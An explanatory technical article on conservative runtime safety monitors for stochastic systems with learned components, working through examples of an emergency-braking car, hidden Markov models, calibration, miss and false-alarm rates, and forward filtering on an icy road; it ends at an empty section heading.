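# Conservative runtime safety monitors for stochastic systems with learned components

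## What a runtime safety monitor does and what makes it conservative

A runtime safety monitor is a program that reads a machine's observations while the machine operates and outputs a risk estimate or an alarm. Engineers use these monitors in cars, aircraft, underwater vehicles and robots. An alarm usually triggers a fallback, a simple safe action such as braking, breaking off a landing or handing control to a person. The approach belongs to runtime verification, the branch of computer science concerned with checking one execution of a system as it happens, whereas design-time verification tries to cover every possible execution before the system enters service.

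Learned components are parts of a system, such as a neural network that recognises objects, that engineers fit to data instead of deriving from known equations. They are hard to verify at design time because a proof made before deployment has to rely on assumptions about how they will behave in untested surroundings, as Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues point out in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The safety proof assumes that the errors of its sonar perception stay within a fixed bound and that the vehicle responds to commands as its model predicts. Particles in the water can break the first assumption, and a strong current can break the second. A monitor can watch for such failures while the vehicle is under way.

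Researchers call a monitor conservative if it never overstates how safe the system is. They define this requirement in several exact ways, and a monitor can meet one definition without meeting another.

### The loop of a braking car

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, studied a car with automatic emergency braking in the driving simulator CARLA. The car approaches a stationary obstacle, and a neural network named YOLO11 classifies each camera image as showing the obstacle or not. Two numbers describe the state of the car, its distance d to the obstacle and its speed v. Over a time step of length τ they change as follows, where b is the braking power:

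d(t + τ) = d(t) − τ·v(t)

v(t + τ) = v(t) − τ·b(t)

The controller uses two quantities to choose between no braking, light braking and full braking. The time to collision is d/v. The warning index is (d − s)/(2v), where s is the distance the car needs to stop and 2v is the distance it travels during a driver's two-second reaction time. The car does not brake while both quantities exceed their thresholds. It brakes lightly when only one is at or below its threshold, and fully when both are. If the network does not detect the obstacle, the car does not brake.

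Suppose full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second, it then needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The safety requirement is that the car stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle. If it starts 50 metres away, full braking must begin within the first 20 metres of travel, which take one second. If the detector fails for longer than that, a violation is unavoidable. In the simulator, 330 of 500 runs from this distance and speed ended in a crash, giving a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the true crash probability.

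Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, write the loop for systems of this kind in a general form:

- Y(t) = g(X(t), V(t)). The true state X gives rise to an observation Y, which noise V distorts.
- (X̂(t), Z(t)) = h(Z(t − 1), Y(t), W(t)). An estimator combines the observation with a memory Z of earlier ones and produces a state estimate X̂. W stands for any randomness inside the estimator.
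- U(t) = c(X̂(t)). The controller turns the estimate into a command U.
- X(t + 1) = f(X(t), U(t)). The command and the laws of motion produce the next state.

In the car, X holds the distance and the speed, Y is the detector's output, and U is the braking power. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) gave an earlier version of the car a small memory too. The controller received a detection only if at least two of the last three network outputs were detections.

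Randomness enters mainly through V. Two images from the same distance differ in light, weather and sensor noise, and the network may find the obstacle in one and miss it in the other. Since the command depends on the detection, the braking is random too, even though the controller follows a fixed rule. W matters for estimators that use random numbers, such as particle filters, which keep many guesses about the state and randomly perturb them at each step. Other formulations add a random disturbance to f, for example to model gusts of wind.

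The learned part of the car is in g. Engineers derived f from physics and wrote c themselves, but nobody has an equation for the chance that a large neural network recognises an obstacle at 40 metres in rain, so that chance has to be estimated from samples. The underwater vehicle also has a neural network for its controller c, and some robots use a model f of their own motion that engineers fitted to data.

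### Risk over a horizon

A safety requirement names a set of unsafe states and a horizon, the number T of future time steps over which safety counts. The car meets the requirement at time t if its distance to the obstacle stays above 5 metres from t to t + T. Risk is the probability of a violation within the horizon, given what the monitor has observed so far:

risk(t) = P(X enters the unsafe set within T steps | observations up to t)

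*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the path of true states from the trace of observations, and defines a monitor as a function that assigns each trace a number between 0 and 1. Two runs with the same trace therefore get the same risk, even if one car is about to hit something and the other is not.

The monitor raises an alarm when its risk estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. An alarm triggers the fallback, which may prevent the predicted violation, so a correct alarm can look like a false one. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which tunes warning systems for drivers and for robots that grasp objects, handles this by defining danger as what would happen without a warning.

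An exact calculation of the risk would have to account for every possible future. A detector with two possible outputs can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different output sequences over ten time steps and about 10¹⁵ over fifty, and each sequence can start from any state the car might now occupy. Algorithms save much of this work by merging futures that pass through the same state, but they still require a lot of computation. Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) analysed two simulated water tanks that must neither run dry nor overflow. With 101 possible levels in each tank and five settings of the controls, there were 101 × 101 × 5 = 51,005 starting situations. Computing the ten-step safety probabilities for all of them took about 24 hours on a server that ran 50 calculations at a time. Each calculation therefore took roughly 85 seconds, whereas the driver of the car in the example above has one second.

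### Markov models, beliefs and model checking

Many monitors rely on a simplified model of the machine, called a Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present state.

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each transition between them. Suppose a car has two chances to notice an obstacle, with probability 0.6 from afar and 0.9 from nearby, and stops safely if it notices the obstacle either time. It crashes only if it misses both times, so the risk is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) builds a chain for a car and a pedestrian from the detector's confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector reports each kind of object when a given kind is present.

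A Markov decision process adds choices to which the model assigns no probability. In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021), a robot on a grid can head east or south-east. If it heads east, it arrives with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The robot's controller makes this choice, but a choice can also represent missing detail. The braking car's distance and speed vary continuously, and in the 2021 study Cleaveland and colleagues divided them into boxes to obtain a finite model. From one box the car can reach several others, depending on its exact distance and speed. The model doesn't record these exact values, so it treats the next box as an open choice.

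Suppose the detector misses the obstacle from afar with probability 0.4. The car may then arrive either in a box where it still stops in time with probability 0.9 or in a closer box where that probability is 0.7. The risk of not stopping in time is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 in the first case and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 in the second, and a cautious analysis reports 0.12.

Probabilistic model checking computes such numbers automatically. The user states the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "the distance always exceeds 5 metres". The program then finds the smallest and largest probability that the model satisfies the requirement, over all ways of settling the choices the model leaves open. For a fixed horizon of T steps, it can work backwards. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in all others. For each additional step, the program computes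 the risk of a safe state by averaging the previous round's risks for its possible successors, weighted by the transition probabilities. Where the model leaves a choice open, the program uses the option with the highest risk. After T rounds, it has the T-step risk of every state.

The method dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace its later spread to airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft, and more recently to robots. PRISM and Storm are two well-established programs for it. With a fixed horizon, the calculation ends after T rounds. For requirements without a time limit, such programs usually repeat the rounds to get increasingly close approximations, and only some variants of the method guarantee how accurate the result is (Kwiatkowska et al., 2021). Even an exact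 result describes only the model, and a learned detector makes it hard to establish how well the model matches the machine.

On a real road the true state is out of view. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain in which each state produces observations with certain probabilities, and the monitor receives only the observations. From these it computes a belief, a probability distribution over the states the system may be in. At each time step it first moves the belief forward according to the transition probabilities, and then corrects it with Bayes' rule:

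new belief in s = P(observation | s) × predicted belief in s ÷ (sum of the same product over all states)

Suppose an obstacle is ahead with probability 0.2, and the detector reports an obstacle with probability 0.9 if one is there and 0.1 if not. When the detector reports nothing, the probability of an obstacle falls to 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9), about 0.027. If an obstacle missed at this distance leads to a crash half the time and a clear road never does, the risk of a crash is 0.027 × 0.5, or about 1.4%.

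A second empty reading would lower the belief to 0.003 only if the errors of the two readings were independent, which they are not in the braking car. Cleaveland and colleagues noted in 2021 that consecutive detections correlate because the weather and the car's position hardly change between images. If the second image repeats the failure of the first, the belief should stay at 0.027, about nine times as high. An estimator that ignores this correlation becomes overconfident within a few frames, as does any risk estimate based on it.

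*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) covers systems with both hidden states and nondeterministic choices. In its example, an aircraft is about to land, a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway, and the monitor receives noisy reports of the vehicle's position. The paper defines the risk of a trace as the average risk of the possible current states, weighted by the belief and maximized over all ways of resolving the choices. The monitor therefore has to track a set of beliefs instead of one, and that set can grow exponentially.

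### Meanings of "conservative"

A stated probability is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency. Of all the moments that a calibrated monitor rates 90% safe, 90% turn out safe. With p̂ for the safety probability that the monitor reports, the definition is P(safe | p̂ = p) = p for every p. In the 2023 study Cleaveland and colleagues call a monitor conservative if it satisfies the weaker condition

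P(safe | p̂ = p) ≥ p for every p,

and they prove this property, under assumptions about the model and the state estimates, for a monitor that looks up safety probabilities in a table computed in advance.

A monitor that rates 1,000 moments 90% safe is conservative at that level if 930 of them turn out safe, and overconfident if 850 do. If the moments were independent, the count would typically vary by nine or ten by chance, so chance would not explain either result. But moments from the same run resemble one another, so 1,000 of them provide less evidence than 1,000 independent moments would.

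This kind of conservatism holds on average over all the moments that received the same rating. Suppose half of the 1,000 moments occurred in fog, and that 430 of those 500 ended safely, as did all 500 in clear weather. The total is still 930, so the monitor still counts as conservative, but in fog it reports 90% when the true figure is 86%.

A monitor can also meet this condition without being useful. One that always reports a safety probability of zero meets it, since no frequency is below zero, but its output carries no information. Even a calibrated monitor can be uninformative. In the CARLA experiment, 170 of 500 runs ended without a crash, so a monitor that reported 34% at the start of every run would be close to calibrated but would not distinguish the cars that stop from those that crash.

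Skurka and colleagues compare a monitor with an ideal one that has the same observations. For each trace, the ideal monitor outputs the best available estimate of the risk. If "best" means the smallest mean squared error and a hidden Markov model describes the system, this estimate is the belief-weighted average from the obstacle example. They call a monitor cautious if, for every trace, the risk it outputs is at least as high as the ideal monitor's estimate.

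A cautious monitor is also conservative in the calibration sense, because if the reported risk is not below the ideal risk on any trace, it is not below the average ideal risk over all traces that share a report. The reverse does not hold. In the fog example, the monitor reports a risk of 10%, but if the observations reveal the fog, the ideal risk in fog averages 14%, so the monitor is not cautious.

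A monitor that is cautious in this sense can still report a low risk when the observations miss a hazard. In the obstacle example, the ideal risk after one empty reading is 1.4%, even if the obstacle is there. A monitor that always reports a risk of 1 is also cautious, so Skurka and colleagues search for the cautious monitor closest to the ideal.

Some monitors output only an alarm and no probability. For these, Luo and colleagues require that the miss rate, the share of real violations that come without an alarm, be at most a chosen number ε:

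P(alarm | violation if no warning comes) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.05, on average no more than 50 of 1,000 dangerous situations pass without a warning. The miss rate is the share of violations that occur without an alarm, while calibration concerns how well the reported risk matches the frequency of violations. A conservative monitor can therefore still have a high miss rate. Of the 1,000 moments with 930 safe outcomes, 70 led to a violation. If the monitor reported a 10% risk at all of these moments, it was conservative, because only 7% led to a violation. But if the alarm sounds only when the reported risk exceeds 20%, the monitor gave no alarm for any of the 70 violations, and its miss rate over these moments is 100%. An alarm that always sounds has a miss rate of zero. Luo and colleagues dismiss it as trivial and therefore also measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe situations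 that trigger an alarm.

Statistical tests of models and certificates usually bound false alarms instead, so their caution is against unnecessary alarms. A certificate here is a function of the state that supports a safety proof as long as its expected value falls, or at least does not rise, while the system moves. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) present monitors that test whether a certificate still holds for the running system. Both guarantee that, if the certificate is valid, the probability of any alarm during the whole run stays below a chosen level. Giacobbe and colleagues accordingly use "conservativeness" to mean avoiding unnecessary intervention. Cao and colleagues call a test more conservative when it demands stronger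 evidence early in a run and is therefore slower to raise an alarm.

A monitor that never raises an alarm meets such a bound perfectly. An alarm from even a sensitive test of this kind means that the data no longer support the certificate. It is not a risk estimate, and Cao and colleagues state that it does not directly predict entry into an unsafe state. The absence of an alarm does not guarantee safety either, because a valid certificate may guarantee only that at least 90% of runs stay safe, and unsafe runs within the remaining 10% are not grounds for an alarm.

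## False alarms against missed violations

At each time step a monitor either raises an alarm or stays silent. The T steps that follow form a window, and each window either contains a violation or is safe. The rates below follow the convention of Luo and colleagues, in which a violation counts if it would occur without a warning:

- The miss rate m is the share of windows with a violation in which the monitor raises no alarm.
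- The false-alarm rate f is the share of safe windows in which it raises one.
- Precision is the share of alarms that precede a real violation.
- Silent risk is the share of windows without an alarm that contain a violation.

Many papers report recall, which is 1 − m, instead of the miss rate.

A driver who hears an alarm needs to know the precision, and a driver who hears nothing relies on the silent risk. Both depend on the base rate p, the share of all windows that contain a violation:

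precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

silent risk = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

### Rare violations

Suppose that 10 windows in every 10,000 contain a violation, and that a monitor has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1% per window. Over 100,000 windows the expected counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

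Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, a precision of about 9%. The risk of a violation when there is no alarm is about 1 in 20,000, compared with a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Catching the five missed violations would barely change the precision, because most alarms come from safe windows, which are far more numerous. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

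Precision measured in a test with many crashes therefore does not apply to ordinary operation. In the CARLA experiment with the braking car, 66% of runs ended in a crash. At that base rate, a monitor with the same miss and false-alarm rates would have a precision of 99.5%.

Low precision can also weaken the response to real alarms. Jones warns in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that frequent unnecessary alerts reduce drivers' trust in a collision warning system.

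### From steps to runs

The probability of a false alarm grows with the length of a run. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a safe run of 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If false alarms at different steps are not independent, a per-step rate of 1% over 100-step runs can produce a per-run rate anywhere from 1% to 100%. The per-run rate is 1% if the alarm sounds at every step of one run in a hundred and never in the others, and 100% if every run contains exactly one false alarm. An engineer who wants at most 5% of safe runs to contain a false alarm can set the per-step rate to 0.05%. This works under any dependence between steps, because the probability of at least one false alarm is never greater than the sum of the 100 per-step probabilities. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) avoids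 the conversion by defining the false-alarm rate per run, as the probability of at least one alarm during a safe sequence.

Checking repeatedly reduces missed violations. If a monitor has a 50% chance of missing a developing violation at each step, it misses the violation at all five steps in about 3% of cases. Requiring two alarms in a row before triggering the fallback would cut the false-alarm rate in the 100-step example from 63% to about 1% per run, but it would raise the miss rate over the five steps from 3% to 41%. Both calculations assume independent errors. A camera that fails in fog may fail at all five steps, in which case the extra checks add little.

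### The threshold curve

The score that a monitor compares with its threshold can be a risk estimate or any other number that is higher when the situation looks more dangerous. Each threshold produces one pair of error rates. Lowering the threshold from its maximum to its minimum moves the monitor from no alarms (f = 0, m = 1) to constant alarms (f = 1, m = 0), and the pairs form a curve. Engineers usually plot it as 1 − m against f and call it the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

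Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for safe windows and 2 for windows with a violation. A threshold of 1 gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 16% each. Lowering the threshold to about 0.36 reduces the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-alarm rate to 36%. For the monitor in the rare-violation example, with 5% misses and 1% false alarms, the two means would have to be about four standard deviations apart.

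More data would not remove this limit. With unlimited recordings, an engineer could locate the two distributions exactly and choose the best threshold, but a window with a score of 1 would still be equally typical of both groups. Luo and colleagues describe the two extremes. If the distributions do not overlap, some threshold makes no errors, and if they are identical, the score cannot distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. Every threshold then gives m = 1 − f, which is no better than sounding the alarm at random. When data is limited, guaranteeing a given miss rate requires more false alarms than the overlap alone would.

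Engineers can trade false alarms against missed violations by changing a monitor's threshold, but they need a better score to reduce both. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) shows both effects in experiments with a small simulated racing car. The monitor predicts the car's path over the next five steps and raises an alarm if the predicted clearance from the walls is too small. Under normal conditions, adding a safety margin based on recent prediction errors raised recall from 0.40 to 0.90 but lowered precision from 0.93 to 0.56. With strong noise added to the car's laser distance sensor, the monitor with the margin had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.61. Retraining the path predictor on its own large errors raised these to 0.98 and 0.79.

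A common summary of the curve is the area under it, which equals the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random safe case. In the example with means of 0 and 2, the area is 0.92, yet a monitor that misses 5% of violations raises false alarms in 36% of safe cases. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found that the area can also mislead in other ways when they tested monitors on simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks. Every failed run lasted until the 220-step time limit, whereas successful runs ended earlier. A score that only counted elapsed steps therefore achieved a perfect area of 1, with no information about what had gone wrong. For another monitor, which counted the time since the arm last made progress, the area fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers considered only the early part of each run.

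### The likelihood-ratio test

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, established which tests give the best curve for a given set of observations. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability in windows with a violation divided by its probability in safe windows. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the test that raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold has the lowest miss rate.

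Suppose a monitor receives one of four possible readings:

| Reading | Probability if a violation follows | Probability if the window is safe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.04 | 7.5 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

Sounding the alarm on reading A catches 50% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding reading B catches another 30% and raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, so the monitor misses 20% of violations. Sounding the alarm only on one in five occurrences of reading C would also give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would catch only 3% of violations. For any limit on the false-alarm rate, the monitor catches the most violations by adding readings in decreasing order of their likelihood ratios. To miss only 5% of violations, it has to add every occurrence of C to A and B, which raises the false-alarm rate to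 30%.

Bayes' rule connects the ratio to risk:

risk / (1 − risk) = likelihood ratio × p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side grows with the likelihood ratio, so a threshold on the exact risk gives the best trade-off curve. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the risks after readings A to D are about 4.8%, 0.75%, 0.06% and 0.007%. Any score that ranks the readings in the same order gives the same curve. A monitor that doubles every risk is conservative, but it raises the same alarms as an exact monitor if the engineer also doubles the threshold.

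Uneven caution causes more false alarms. If engineers have little data on reading C, they may assign it a cautious risk estimate of 10%, above the 4.8% for reading A. Every threshold that catches A then also triggers alarms on C, which raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to at least 26%.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states the result for simple hypotheses, which fully specify the probabilities of all observations. Those probabilities are rarely all known when a monitor watches a learned component. The models of Junges and colleagues leave some choices open, and different ways of settling these choices can give different likelihood ratios, so there may be no single ranking that is best for every way of settling them.

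### A threshold from costs

The curve shows which pairs of error rates are possible. Choosing among them requires a judgement about how bad each error is, a problem that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, treats for classifiers in general. Let c_false be the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a missed violation, and let r be the current risk. Suppose for now that a correct alarm always prevents the violation and costs nothing. The expected cost of an alarm is then (1 − r)·c_false, and the expected cost of silence is r·c_miss. The alarm is cheaper when

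r > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

If a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, and in the example above the monitor should raise an alarm only on reading A. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the monitor should raise an alarm on reading B too.

The balance between false alarms and missed violations depends on the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground with the sensors on elevator doors. An unnecessary intervention can disrupt an aircraft's mission, so the system's designers accept very few false alarms. Reopening an elevator door for no reason does little harm, but closing it on a person can cause injury.

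Real fallbacks sometimes fail. If the fallback prevents a violation only with probability q, and an alarm before a real violation costs c_alarm in itself, the threshold becomes

r > c_false / (c_false + q·c_miss − c_alarm)

as long as q·c_miss is greater than c_alarm. With a cost ratio of 99, a negligible c_alarm and a fallback that works half the time, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. A less effective fallback justifies fewer alarms, since each alarm prevents less harm.

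These formulas require the true risk. If the threshold is 1% and the true risk is 0.5%, a conservative monitor that reports 2% raises an unjustified alarm.

### Conservative probabilities and the miss rate

A calibrated monitor is always conservative, but it can still miss every violation. Suppose 1% of windows end in a violation and the monitor always reports a 99% probability of safety. An alarm that sounds only when the reported probability drops below 98% will never sound.

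The reason is general. Let the alarm sound when the reported risk exceeds θ, so that every silent window has a reported risk of at most θ. Since violations are no more frequent than a conservative monitor reports, averaging over all silent windows gives

silent risk ≤ θ

In the example the silent risk is 1%, within the bound of 2%. The miss rate has a different denominator, since it divides the silent violations by all violations:

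m = P(no alarm) × silent risk / p ≤ θ / p

With θ = 2% and p = 1%, this bound is 200%, so it doesn't limit the miss rate. The bound guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% only if the threshold is at most 0.05·p. If violations occur in 1% of windows, the alarm would have to sound whenever the reported safety fell below 99.95%, so the monitor that always reports 99% would sound all the time. If violations occur in 0.1% of windows, the alarm would have to sound below 99.995%, and engineers would need a very large number of recorded windows to check whether reports that close to certainty are accurate.

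A low miss rate does not guarantee that violations are unlikely when the monitor is silent. An alarm that sounds at random in 95% of windows misses only 5% of violations, but a violation is as likely in its silent windows as in the average window. Conservatism also does not guarantee a minimum precision, because a conservative monitor may overstate the risk in any window by any amount.

A monitor with the stronger property that Skurka and colleagues call cautious can be compared with the ideal monitor, because it never reports a lower risk. At the same threshold, it raises an alarm whenever the ideal monitor would, so its miss rate is no higher and its false-alarm rate is no lower. But the ideal monitor's own miss rate can be high if the observations contain little information about the hazard.

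### Warning time

The miss rate counts a violation as caught even if the alarm comes too late to prevent it. At 20 metres per second, the braking car must start braking fully at least 30 metres from the obstacle to stay outside the 5-metre limit. At that distance, it is 1.25 seconds from a violation if it doesn't brake. An alarm 20 metres from the obstacle comes only 0.75 seconds before the violation, too late to prevent it.

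Lin and colleagues report the number of steps between the alarm and the violation as a separate measure, capped at five. In the racing-car test under normal conditions, the safety margin caused false alarms but also raised the average warning time from 2.75 to 4.50 steps. Later alarms can lead to more unsafe runs. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which an alarm stopped the system, 10.56% of runs became unsafe. Two settings that delayed the alarm raised this share to 22.22% and 36.11%.

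Winder and Kuchar (2004), in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, plot the probability that an alert would succeed against the probability that it would be unnecessary at each moment of an encounter. Early in a dangerous encounter both are high, because there is plenty of room to escape but the hazard may still resolve itself. Both fall as the hazard approaches, and both reach zero if the system never alerts and a collision becomes unavoidable. The best moment to alert is when an alert is almost certainly necessary and almost certain to work, but uncertainty about the future often means that no such moment exists.

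The cost-based threshold does not account for the option of waiting. If the next sensor reading will probably show whether there is a danger, and the fallback will still work then, it can be better to delay the alert by one step even though the current risk exceeds the threshold. Winder and Kuchar include these later opportunities to alert by modelling alerting as a Markov decision process.

An earlier warning system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for aircraft approaching parallel runways, bases its alerts on whether escape is still safe. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) explains that the system simulates an evasive climbing turn and withholds the alert while the probability of a collision during that turn is below 0.001. This rule directly controls the safety of the escape but not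 the rate of false alarms, because the turn can become too risky even when the aircraft would pass each other safely without it.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how long a run can still be rescued. They saved the complete state of the simulated robot arm and its controller at regular intervals, then restarted from each saved state several times, both with the controller simply continuing and with a scripted recovery movement first. They counted a state as recoverable if its estimated chance of success was at least 50%. In one setting with 66 failed runs, 14 contained a recoverable state if the controller simply continued, and 34 did if the recovery movement was also available. With both options, the last recoverable state came at step 64 in the median run, but the monitor that tracked progress raised its alarms on failed runs at step 133 on average.

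They also calculated whether stopping the arm and starting again would save time. In this task a failure loses only the time until the 220-step limit, while a false alarm discards a run that would have succeeded. The progress monitor caught 88% of failures, but at its average alarm time it would break even only with a false-alarm rate of 1.01% per run. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so using it took more time than never intervening. With failures in about 14% of runs, these figures imply that roughly two thirds of its alarms were real, while breaking even would have required about 93%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%. The break-even rate is much higher where a failure means a crash rather than a wasted attempt.

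### Judging an alarm after the fallback

If the fallback had prevented all 95 violations that the monitor caught in the rare-violation example, the operating log would contain 1,094 alarms, none of them followed by a violation, and five violations without an alarm. Calculated from this log alone, the monitor's precision would be zero and its miss rate 100%, even though the monitor and fallback together had prevented 95% of violations.

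A fallback can also cause harm. A driver who swerves to avoid an imaginary obstacle may hit another car. The log would then contain an alarm followed by a crash, which would make the false alarm look correct. In one of the robot-arm settings, 50 of 51 failed runs had a recoverable state, and the scripted recovery movement reduced that number to 43.

Winder and Kuchar note that analysts have estimated false-alarm rates from models of what happens with and without an alert. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, estimates these rates for road vehicles from models of the sensors, the vehicle's motion and the driver's response. The estimates are only as accurate as those models. In a simulator, researchers can restore the same state and run it forward with and without the intervention, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did. On a real machine,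 engineers can record the alarms without acting on them, but only where they can accept any violations that follow.

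## Proof from a known model of a partly hidden system

If engineers have a probabilistic model of a machine and its sensors, and assume the model is correct, they can calculate the risk of a trace exactly. They have to infer only the machine's current state, because the sensors reveal just part of it.

### Forward filtering on an icy road

In a small example, van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, model a car that is on a dry stretch of road, on an icy stretch or off the road. Its sensor recognises dry road but gives the reading "icy" both on ice and off the road. At each time step the car changes state with these probabilities:

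| From | To dry road | To ice | To off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| Ice | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Off the road | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The monitor computes its belief by forward filtering, which repeats the prediction and correction steps from the obstacle example for each reading. Suppose the readings are dry, icy, icy.

1. Only dry road produces the reading "dry", so the car is on dry road with probability 1.
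2. The model predicts ice with probability 9/10 and off the road with probability 1/10. Both states produce the reading "icy", so the second reading rules out neither. The probability that the car is off the road is 1/10.
3. From ice, the car moves to dry road with probability 9/10 × 1/2 = 18/40, stays on ice with probability 9/40 and leaves the road with probability 9/40. A car that had already left the road stays off it, which adds 4/40 and makes 13/40. The third reading rules out dry road, so the probability of being off the road is 13/40 ÷ (13/40 + 9/40) = 13/22, or 59%.

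Another icy reading would raise the probability to 61/70, or 87%. A dry reading would return it to zero.

These figures concern the car's present state. To account for future violations, engineers assign each state the probability of a violation within the horizon. For a horizon of one step, that probability is 1/10 on dry road, 1/4 on ice and 1 off the road. The risk after the observations "dry, icy" is therefore 9/10 × 1/4 + 1/10 × 1 = 32.5%. A model checker can compute the risk of every state before the car sets off. During the drive, the monitor only updates the belief and uses it to take the weighted average of these risks.

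If the model is right, this average equals, for every trace, the risk that the ideal monitor of Skurka and colleagues would output. Forward filtering is therefore conservative without a safety margin, and each reading requires only one pass through the model's transitions.

Rounding can invalidate the guarantee. If the monitor rounded the 1/10 to zero after the second reading, it would report 1/2 instead of 13/22 after the third. Junges and colleagues give an example in which dropping a probability of 1/4 makes the next reading appear impossible. They conclude that dropping small probabilities can cause an error of any size.

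### Choices that the model leaves open

Suppose the driver may slow down on ice, which lowers the probability of leaving the road from 1/4 to 1/20 and raises the probability of reaching dry road to 7/10. The model doesn't give the probability that the driver slows down. After the readings dry, icy, icy, the probability that the car is off the road is 59% if the driver kept the same speed and 39% if the driver slowed down. After one more icy reading, the probability has four possible values, 74%, 78%, 86% and 87%, because the driver had two opportunities to slow down. The number of combinations of the driver's choices doubles with every further icy reading.

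A monitor can discard some of these beliefs. A driver who chooses at random produces a belief between the others, so the possible beliefs fill a convex shape, and the highest risk always occurs at one of its corners. In the example, an icy reading leaves only two possible states, so the beliefs lie on a line segment and the monitor needs to keep only its two ends, 74% and 87%.

With more hidden states, the shape can have far more corners. Junges and colleagues construct a series of models with 2n + 1 states in which the shape has 2ⁿ corners after three readings. The machine is in one of n components with equal probability, and for each component an open choice determines whether it is in a "high" or a "low" state. Such a model with 41 states has more than a million corners. A monitor cannot safely keep only the riskiest corners, because later readings can turn a low-risk belief into the riskiest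 one.

The alternative is to work with the whole trace at once and never list the beliefs. Junges and colleagues unroll the model along the trace, which means that they make one copy of its states for each reading. Whenever a path produces a reading that differs from the trace, they send it back to the start. For dry, icy, icy, a path through the icy-road model ends off the road with probability 13/40, ends on ice with probability 9/40 and returns to the start with probability 18/40. If x is the probability of eventually ending off the road, then

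x = 13/40 + (18/40)·x

which gives x = 13/22, the same result as forward filtering.

Unrolling the model helps because the risk is a conditional probability, a ratio of two numbers that both depend on the open choices, so a program cannot optimise them separately. In the example with the slowing driver, the largest numerator is 0.325 and the smallest denominator is 0.37, which would give a risk of 88%, but no single driver produces both numbers. In the unrolled model, the ratio becomes the probability of reaching a particular state, which ordinary model checking can maximise over all choices. The unrolled model grows in proportion to the length of the trace, so the calculation takes polynomial time.

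The calculated risk is never lower than the true risk if the model allows the real behaviour, but this guarantee can lead to false alarms. Suppose the driver could also steer onto dry road whenever the car would otherwise have stayed on ice, while the probability of leaving the road remained 1/4. If the driver always did this, only cars off the road would give two icy readings in a row, and the calculated risk after the readings dry, icy, icy would be 100%. This behaviour causes no additional accidents, but because the model allows it, the monitor has to report the higher figure even if real drivers never act this way.

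### Speed on simulated traces

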